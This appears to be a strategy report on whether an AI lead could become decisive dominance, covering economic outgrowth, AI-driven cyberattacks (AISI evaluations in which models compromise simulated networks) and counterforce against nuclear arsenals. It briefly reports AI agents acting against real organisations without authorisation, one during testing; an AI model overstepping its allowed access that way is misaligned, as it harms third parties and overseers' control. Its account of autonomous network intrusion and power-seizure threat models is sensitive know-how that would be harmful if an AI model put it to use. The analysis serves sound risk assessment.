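Today a country can't simply buy a larger workforce, but after AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, then spend the extra output on more of them. Davidson argues that growth would then speed up as the economy grew, so a larger economy would also grow faster. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the gap stays at 14 years. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is enough for seven doublings, so the leader's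 economy is 128 times as large.

Trade makes a permanent lead harder to achieve. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, tried to grow alone, the countries with the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind.

He thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, its share would rise to about 72%, and the same increase would bring China to two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries and the American economy was already larger than Britain's by 1900. A bloc would have an easier start, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia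 together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that still had more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

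Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. After AGI, American companies would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would be in other countries. Selling AI services to a German manufacturer could be very profitable, but the new robots would then be built in Germany, where Germans could study them and the government could tax them. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that make its own companies and citizens richer.

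Davidson therefore thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen through a bloc of American allies extending today's export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might also do it. But members of a bloc would have a reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country, whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

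### How quickly rivals could copy

Davidson also posted *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong, where Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If China's AI made technology advance at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to understand a Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. Fewer people would know the secrets, so spying would also become harder.

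Davidson answered that the followers would have AI as well. Copying a product starts with more clues than inventing it, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo was imagining a follower without comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining one that had AI only somewhat behind the leader's or could buy access to the leader's own. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead during a very fast explosion might leave Germany unable to catch up by using Chinese AI. But he added that the software explosion would eventually end, and if the industrial expansion then took many more years, the follower would have time to recover.

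Kokotajlo thought even a small country might win with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He reasoned that at 100 times the normal pace, six months corresponds to about 50 years of military progress. This holds only if the lead is still six months long after progress has accelerated, and Kokotajlo had already withdrawn the claim in his 2019 argument that a leader stays the same amount of time ahead when everyone speeds up.

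The argument about diffusion therefore depends on how long an AI lead would last and whether the leader would sell its best systems. Leads are now four to eight months and companies compete for foreign customers, which is closer to Davidson's picture. Conditions would move towards Kokotajlo's if one project automated its research well before the others and kept the results to itself.

### Factories, machines and power stations

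Software can improve in weeks, but an economy also needs machines, buildings and electricity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. It instead asks how fast physical capital could reproduce itself if human labour were no longer a limit. Government tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as how much steel and electricity go into machinery. From these, one can calculate how long a fully automated economy would take to duplicate its factories.

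Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from US industry data that an economy with AGI could double its output roughly every year. Output has usually doubled about every 30 years, so this would be very fast by historical standards, but still too slow to turn a short lead into dominance by growth alone. If two economies of equal size began this expansion seven months apart, the leader would be only 1.5 times as large once both were doubling yearly. For the leader to be 128 times as large, output would have to double every month.

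The expansion would probably start more slowly, because much of today's industry makes goods for consumers and would have to switch to making machines. Some of the most important facilities also take years to build. Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. AI might shorten these times, but construction would still require pouring concrete, installing equipment and connecting a power supply.

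AI could raise output before there are many robots. *The industrial explosion* estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold if AI directed human workers, because workers would be twice as productive, organisations would run three times as well, and about twice as many people would do manual work. But this early growth would depend on people, and most of the world's people live outside the leading country.

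The chip industry shows how much power a supplier could have over the leader. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. Davidson suggested that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from an AI company with a six-month lead, since it could wait six months and work with a rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI might buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to help build a competitor. Davidson thought that going around ASML would still take many months, and a delay that long could use up a six-month lead.

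A single company would face a harder version of the same problem. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. It would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. If its capital doubled yearly instead, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson initially thought monthly doubling unlikely, then became less sceptical after considering that a company might start with much better AI than basic AGI. He still thinks it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

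Kokotajlo puts the chance of a much faster route at between 5% and 50%. In that scenario, superintelligent AI would work out the theory of microscopic self-copying machines, test designs in laboratories around the world and have working versions in under three months. These machines would avoid most of the limits on ordinary factories, but nobody knows how to build them.

### From wealth to lasting power

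Outgrowing the world would not necessarily make the leader permanently dominant. Davidson points out that the leader would eventually approach the limits of technology, and other countries could then catch up. He suggests that the leader could stay dominant by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources, and rivals would have a strong motive to resist if it tried.

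An economic advantage might lead to military dominance much earlier. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of Forethought's interview podcast, raises the possibility that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. Output has recently taken that long to double, so an economy twice as large might have the technology its rival would reach 30 years later. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more technologically advanced. India's economy is much larger than Switzerland's, yet its technology is not generally decades ahead.

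Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, objected to Davidson that economic size gives little control over a nuclear power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country with an economy that large would probably also gain the technology to remove its rival's ability to retaliate.

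Growth is also slow compared with the other routes to dominance. A run that takes ten years to reach a hundredfold gap leaves time for elections, new alliances and large military programmes, even if AI systems make every research decision. If λ_x were 0.25, the middle of its positive range, and nothing else affected the gap, the leader would need about four years to go from five times as rich to a hundred times as rich. The Soviet Union took about as long to match the American atomic bomb. Even the fastest runs, which take three years, leave time for a government to notice new power stations and data centres and decide what to do about them.

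The follower might still fail to act, because in the early years a leader pulling away looks much like a leader enjoying an ordinary boom. Sytsma warns that a follower that waits for proof may wait until its options no longer work. The follower could also overestimate the danger. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the game each does better by sabotaging the other. A leader that relies on growth has to get through years when its rival can see it pulling away and can still interfere.

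## Whether cyberattacks at machine speed could disable a rival

A cyberattack could spare the leader those years, because it might be over before the rival's government had met. In the strong form of this claim, the leader's AI finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems across the rival's whole country at once, faster than defenders can respond. The attack disables the rival's AI projects, its economy or its military command, leaving it no chance to catch up.

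How long the damage has to last depends on the target. An attack on AI projects adds to the lead, so even a short stoppage could matter if progress is fast. If AI capability doubles every month and the attack halts the rival's research for three months, the leader's advantage grows eightfold. If capability doubles every four months, the same attack multiplies the advantage by only 1.7. An attack on military command might need to work for only a few days, provided the leader had other forces ready to exploit it. Damage to an economy would have to last for years to keep it from supporting a competing AI programme.

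### What AI has done in tests

The most detailed public evidence comes from AISI's simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. AISI gave each model a starting point inside the network and up to 100 million tokens to take it over. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so it would probably have got further with more tokens.

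AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial systems.

Like METR, AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, but for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the slower pace multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

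For this measure, a model has to succeed 80% of the time, and AISI limits it to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But the tasks test separate skills on systems without active defenders, so we can't infer from the trend how many additional defended networks a model could break into.

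AISI therefore built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

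GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 10,000 such attacks would cost about $1.7 million. A state with enough chips could afford to attack many networks at once.

Both simulations were easier than a well-defended network in important respects:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A well-defended network |
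|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Closer to the protected systems than AISI intended, because of a setup error | Outside |
| Way in | AISI planted one | AISI planted none | There may be none |
| Automatic protection | None | Some, with one Windows safeguard turned off | Full |
| People or AI responding to an attack | None | None | A security team |

AISI had also turned off the models' own safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack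 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum because the models did original research of a kind AISI hadn't seen before.

AI seems to be improving faster at breaking into systems than at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that the success rate for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, while the rate for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra at its "Critical" cyber level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level by meeting either of two tests, both of which involve hardened targets. The two assessments are hard to reconcile unless the companies mean different things by "hardened".

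Criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in November 2026 that automated attack tools were behind many incidents at American government bodies and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA's view that the tools add speed and scale but no new techniques. Using one tool, ARTEX, some attackers have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. AI agents also acted against real organisations without authorisation in several incidents in 2026, one of them during AISI's testing.

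Most of these attacks probably fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine. In another campaign, attackers targeted more than 2,250 customer environments, and investigators found that they had compromised at least 162, or about 7%. The true numbers may be higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers mostly connect the tool to cheap Chinese models. A leading state with the best models would do better, but disabling a rival would take a higher success rate than the 7% that is enough for a thief to make a living.

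### From breaking in to disabling a state

Suppose a country has 50 important targets, and the leader's AI has a 90% chance of disabling each. On average it disables 45, but if the chances are independent, it disables all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. An even chance of disabling all 50 would require a 98.6% success rate on each. Whether the leader needs to disable them all depends on what they are. Losing 45 of 50 large power stations would be a catastrophe for any economy, but a rival with five of its 50 AI data centres left could continue its most important project on a smaller scale.

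The chances wouldn't really be independent, because many organisations run the same software. A flaw in a common product could expose all the targets at once, though one patch could also protect them all. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's widely used security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. CrowdStrike's software already had privileged access to those machines, whereas an attacker would first need to gain similar access and keep it secret.

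The CrowdStrike failure also shows how quickly organisations can recover. About 97% of the affected machines were working again within a week. In 2017 the shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to malware and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Victims can rebuild computers from backups if they have kept some out of the attacker's reach. Damaged machinery can take much longer to replace, more than a year in the case of a large power transformer. An attack that broke many transformers could do lasting harm, but it would require detailed knowledge of the equipment at each site.

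An AI project would probably also recover from an attack that shut down its computers, if it had an offline copy of its models and its chips still worked. An attacker might do more lasting harm by secretly corrupting training runs, so that researchers wasted months looking for the fault. This would depend on staying hidden for a long time rather than on speed.

The leader also has to know that the attack worked. In Zero Energy, the model succeeded when it obtained a particular administrator's credential, so AISI could check the result immediately. In a real attack, a system that stops responding may be broken, but its owner may also have unplugged it, or it may have been a decoy from the start. This uncertainty is tolerable if the aim is to slow a rival's research, but it would be far more dangerous if the leader planned to follow the cyberattack with a military attack.

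### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyberattacks usually achieve less than people expect because of a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an attack takes effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how well the attacker can direct it. An attacker who gains in one tends to lose in the other two.

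A cyberattack makes the victim's own systems do the damage, so the attacker has to learn how those systems work and stay hidden until the damage is done. Maschmeyer points out in Lawfare that a victim who discovers the intrusion can stop it fairly easily by removing the malware, fixing the flaw and cancelling stolen passwords. Attackers who hurry learn less about the system and make more mistakes. Serious damage usually requires more preparation, which gives the victim more time to find the attackers.

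Stuxnet is the best-known example of a slow, carefully controlled attack. The United States and Israel reportedly developed this malware over several years to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It reached the plant's control network, which wasn't connected to the internet, and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from a few months to two years.

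Maschmeyer tested his argument on five major disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine, and he also discusses them in the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*. The table compares Stuxnet with two of these operations and two attacks from the full-scale war that began in 2022.

| Attack | Known preparation | Effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Several years | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Months |
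| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | At least six months | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | At least two months | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Days to weeks |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Not known | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Weeks for some users |
| Kyivstar phone network, December 2023 | At least seven months | About 24 million customers cut off | About a week |

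NotPetya was relatively quick to prepare and extremely destructive, but Russia lost control of it. The malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A leader that attacked a rival through widely used software would run the same risk, since its own companies probably use that software too.

The Viasat attack, which came about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, is the closest of these examples to the opening of a surprise war. It disrupted Ukrainian communications on the day they mattered most. But Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and new satellite terminals from SpaceX began to arrive within days. Russia later attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones, which did far more damage to it than Russian hackers had.

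These cases show how attacks work when people prepare them. If AI can do months of preparation in a day, a leader could attack faster without giving up intensity or control. Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control would still exist, since an even more careful attack would still take longer, but it doesn't limit how much all three can improve together.

Some of the delay may also have been unnecessary. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could take hours, because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's conclusion about "limited utility" leaves out several important factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepts that cyber operations have many uses but maintains that they become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.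 This counts against using them to turn a lead into dominance, a very important goal that the leader would have to achieve before the rival caught up.

Current AI tools still fit the trade-off. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes them as fast but noisy, and Irregular's results also suggest that evasion is the weaker skill. But an attacker who is fast enough may not need to hide for long. In the same article, security researcher Florian Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to shut down an important system can still take an hour. An AI that needs only ten minutes to do its damage would finish before that decision, but defenders alerted in the first hour could stop one that needs 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in a typical run of Zero Energy.

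A leader might try to weaken its rival without disabling it. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, finds that cyber operations can wear an adversary down but cannot manipulate or overthrow it. Sustained attacks could slow a rival's AI research and lengthen the lead, but they would also give the rival a reason to retaliate and time to improve its defences.

### What defenders can do

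Defenders can slow an attack, contain it or recover from it. Keeping the most important systems on a separate network forces an attacker to find another way in. Stuxnet shows that a determined attacker can still succeed, but reaching an isolated plant may require an agent or a careless contractor, and better software doesn't make either of them much faster. Roth recommends removing every service, connection and long-lived password an organisation can do without. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to rehearse recovery from backups.

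AI could also respond to attacks faster than people can. A defensive system might cut a suspicious computer off from the network in seconds, which would close much of the gap that Roth describes. The system would raise some false alarms, and an attacker might trigger them deliberately to make the defender shut down its own systems. A power company or an army would need to be very sure of such a system before letting it disconnect anything important.

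Developers can help by giving defenders their best models first. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, in a limited preview. OpenAI also has a wider programme, Daybreak, to give trusted defenders access to models with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of technology companies through a similar programme, Project Glasswing. Models can already do useful defensive work. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and fixed some real problems they found.

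An illustration shows how much a head start could matter. Suppose the leader develops an AI that finds a new class of flaws, and its rival's developers will have a comparable one 120 days later. The rival's defenders then need 30 days to find and patch the flaws, but they get access to a suitable model 60 days earlier than they would have from their own developers. Their exposure is:

lead + patching time − defenders' head start = 120 + 30 − 60 = 90 days

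The numbers are invented, though a 120-day lead is close to the lower end of the gap that AISI measured on cyber tasks. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Change to the illustration | Exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 90 days |
| Defenders patch in one day | 61 days |
| Defenders have no head start | 150 days |
| The lead is 210 days | 180 days |
| The lead is 30 days | 0 days |

Faster patching shortens the 90-day window of exposure only somewhat, because most of the window comes from the lead. Systems that nobody patches stay exposed however short the lead is. If the leader develops a new model every 60 days, the 90-day windows overlap and exposure is continuous.

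A 90-day window may be too short for a successful attack. Kyivstar's attackers had been in its network for at least seven months before the attack. To succeed within 90 days, the leader needs AI that speeds up the preparation as well as the search for flaws.

The defenders' head start may also help the rival. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who gets early access to their models, and they are unlikely to choose the Chinese army. But China uses Linux, Chrome and other software that American defenders help to patch, so it would also be protected once it installed the patches. A US government that wanted to attack would have a reason to keep the most useful flaws secret, but that would leave American companies exposed to anyone else who found them.

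### Whether attack or defence gains more in the long run

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggest that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attack at first and defence later. When both sides search little, they find few flaws and seldom the same ones, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more ways in. Once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

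Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed.

| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The period when AI finds software flaws faster than organisations can fix them is much more dangerous if an attacker has a lead in AI. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds 90% of them while the defender independently finds and fixes 50%, the attacker has about 45 left to use. Later, when the attacker finds 99% and the defender 90%, it has about ten. A leader's best opportunity might therefore come in the next few years, during this period, and a lead of the same length might be less useful afterwards.

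However, an attacker may need only one flaw. Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. The calculation also assumes that defenders install every patch at once and that nobody writes new software. If companies use AI to produce code much faster, they may add new flaws as quickly as they remove old ones.

It's hard to say how many flaws AI could remove. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a competition in which automated systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that experts have overlooked for years, so the 86% detection rate probably overstates the share of flaws the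 systems would find in ordinary software.

Developers can also avoid whole classes of flaws. Google reduced the share of vulnerabilities in its Android system that came from memory errors from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly by writing new code in languages that prevent these errors. If the number of other vulnerabilities stayed the same, the total fell by about two thirds. AI might speed up this process by translating old code into safer languages. But attackers also use stolen passwords, badly configured systems and deceived employees, so they could still get into some systems even if the software had hardly any flaws. Safer software would also do little to protect factories and power stations that run old equipment their owners can't easily update.

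### What evidence would help to decide

Most tests so far measure what an AI can do to an undefended network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders. AISI intends to strengthen the isolation in Zero Energy and to start some models outside the network and others inside. The most useful thing to learn is how much advantage a lead gives. AISI could measure this by having the newest model attack a network defended by the best model from six months earlier. If the older model usually held out, a lead as long as today's would probably not be enough to disable a well-prepared rival. The claim that machine-speed attacks could disable a rival would be much stronger if the newest model usually won before the defender could isolate anything.

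The case for attack would also be stronger if AI agents could stay hidden in many well-guarded networks for months, or if a real attack did damage that took months to repair. The case for defence would be stronger if companies with early access to the best models began to suffer fewer successful intrusions than similar companies without it, or if each new model found fewer serious flaws in software that earlier models had already searched. A government could learn some of this from exercises on its own power grid and data centres, but learning how well its rival had prepared would be much harder.

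## Whether a leader could escape nuclear retaliation

A cyberattack that shut down a rival's data centres and power stations would not remove its nuclear weapons. If enough of them could survive an attack and reach the leader's cities, the leader would have to avoid anything that might make the rival fire them. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press explains that this second-strike capability is so hard to remove because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic, and easy to deliver, since missile defences always let some through.

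A larger economy or army does little to change this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea's leader would accept a much higher risk to stay in power than the United States would to remove him.

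The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the world had 9,745 usable nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States each have about 1,770 deployed warheads, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026). China has about 620 warheads in total, up from 600 in 2025, according to Startmag, citing SIPRI. The Wire reports that China may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, which implies that it normally keeps most of its arsenal in storage.

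In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat a rival's second-strike capability. The leader could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, disable the command systems used to order a launch, or intercept the missiles in flight. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to prevent retaliation by destroying weapons and command systems.

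### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a rival has 100 weapons and the attack destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average 100 × (1 − p) survive, and the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

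Even a 95% success rate against each of the rival's 100 weapons, which would be superb in most military operations, would almost certainly leave the rival able to retaliate. The leader would need a 99.3% success rate against each weapon to have even a 50% chance of destroying all 100.

Strategists disagree about whether partial success is worth having. Winter-Levy says most academics think it makes little difference, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long been based instead on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. That is a good reason to want counterforce weapons if a nuclear war is coming anyway, but a much weaker reason to start one, since a leader seeking dominance would have to accept losing cities it could have kept by doing nothing.

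The arithmetic also depends on whether we count warheads or the submarines that carry them, because sinking one submarine destroys many warheads. American submarines carry roughly 970 deployed warheads, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), but the United States has only 14 submarines that carry them, and an attacker could hit several in port at once. If a rival had four submarines at sea and the leader had a 95% chance of sinking each, the leader would have an 81% chance of sinking all four, but a single submarine that escaped could fire dozens of warheads.

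### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos don't move, so their protection comes mainly from reinforced concrete. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. The Belfer Center's summary of their work, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

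Press estimates that two warheads from American land-based missiles had a 79% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and have a 96% chance today. If misses are independent, today's figure implies an 80% chance for one warhead and 99.2% for three. Planners used to assign no more than two warheads to each silo because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed, but Press says better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. Of 100 silos attacked with two warheads each, about 21 would have survived in 1985 and four would survive today. With three warheads each, fewer than one would survive on average.

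Better accuracy also allows smaller bombs. The radius an explosion destroys grows with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close to its target needs only an eighth of the power. This could make an attack less deadly for civilians, and a government therefore more willing to consider one.

Most of these gains came from better guidance, not AI. A country that detects incoming missiles may also launch its own before they arrive, in which case the gains don't help because the attacker hits empty silos.

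AI could help more with finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles around Russia and China. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Many launchers have appeared in parades, so an AI could learn to recognise them from the plentiful pictures.

A faster search reduces the number of warheads an attacker needs to destroy a mobile launcher. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 km/h and half an hour passes between the last sighting and the explosion. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys every launcher within 5 km, the attacker needs at least 36 warheads to cover that area. If the delay is only five minutes, the launcher can travel at most 5 km, so one warhead is enough.

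To get the delay that low, the attacker would need missiles very close by or a way to redirect them in flight. According to Press, American nuclear missiles generally don't accept outside guidance, because an enemy could interfere with the signals. The defender also has cheap ways to make the search harder, none of which require AI as good as the leader's. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Nine convincing decoys for each real launcher would multiply the number of warheads needed by ten. Tunnels, bridges and netting over roads can hide launchers from satellites, and in a crisis the defender could attack the satellites themselves.

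Submarines are harder still to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mostly on sound, but modern submarines are very quiet and the ocean is noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI might combine data from sonar, sensors that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar used to look for faint wakes. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors, but most have limited endurance, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

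A defender can confuse such a network by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces protect them. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion to put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be much less reassuring if AI compressed 20 years of naval research into two.

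During parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed it was. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a breakthrough could turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable without warning. Winter-Levy attributes the American success partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and the narrow waters they had to pass through to reach the open Atlantic. He says the tracking never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union.

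Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear powers to keep survivable forces while weaker ones struggle to do so. Press recommends mixing hardened and mobile weapons, because an attack on the mobile ones may take long enough to alert the rest of the force. Lieber and Press's evidence suggests that a leader in AI would have a better chance of escaping retaliation from North Korea than from Russia. China's arsenal is between those two in strength, and it is growing.

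### Intercepting what is launched

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time a defence has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. AI could help predict the warheads' paths, pick out the decoys and design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what enemy decoys look like from data that the enemy controls, and the enemy could stage missile tests to mislead it.

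The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* They could not stop a full Russian attack but might be useful against the few warheads left after a US first strike. If five warheads survived and the United States fired eight interceptors at each, it would stop all five about 99% of the time, assuming that the misses were independent. If the same warheads came with 17 decoys that the defence couldn't tell apart from them, there would be only two interceptors for each object, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would fall to 32%.

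Press expects defences to get better at intercepting survivors in this way. Some new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as older ones, which gives defenders more time to fire, check for a hit and fire again only if necessary. Pimpale goes further and argues that AI could make interceptors so cheap that a superpower could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The orbital interceptors would cost $100 billion at $1 million each, but $2 trillion at $20 million each, so the argument depends heavily on AI reducing the cost of making and launching them.

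Winter-Levy says the United States might spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defense system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, so an attacker can often add targets for less than the defender pays to shoot at them.

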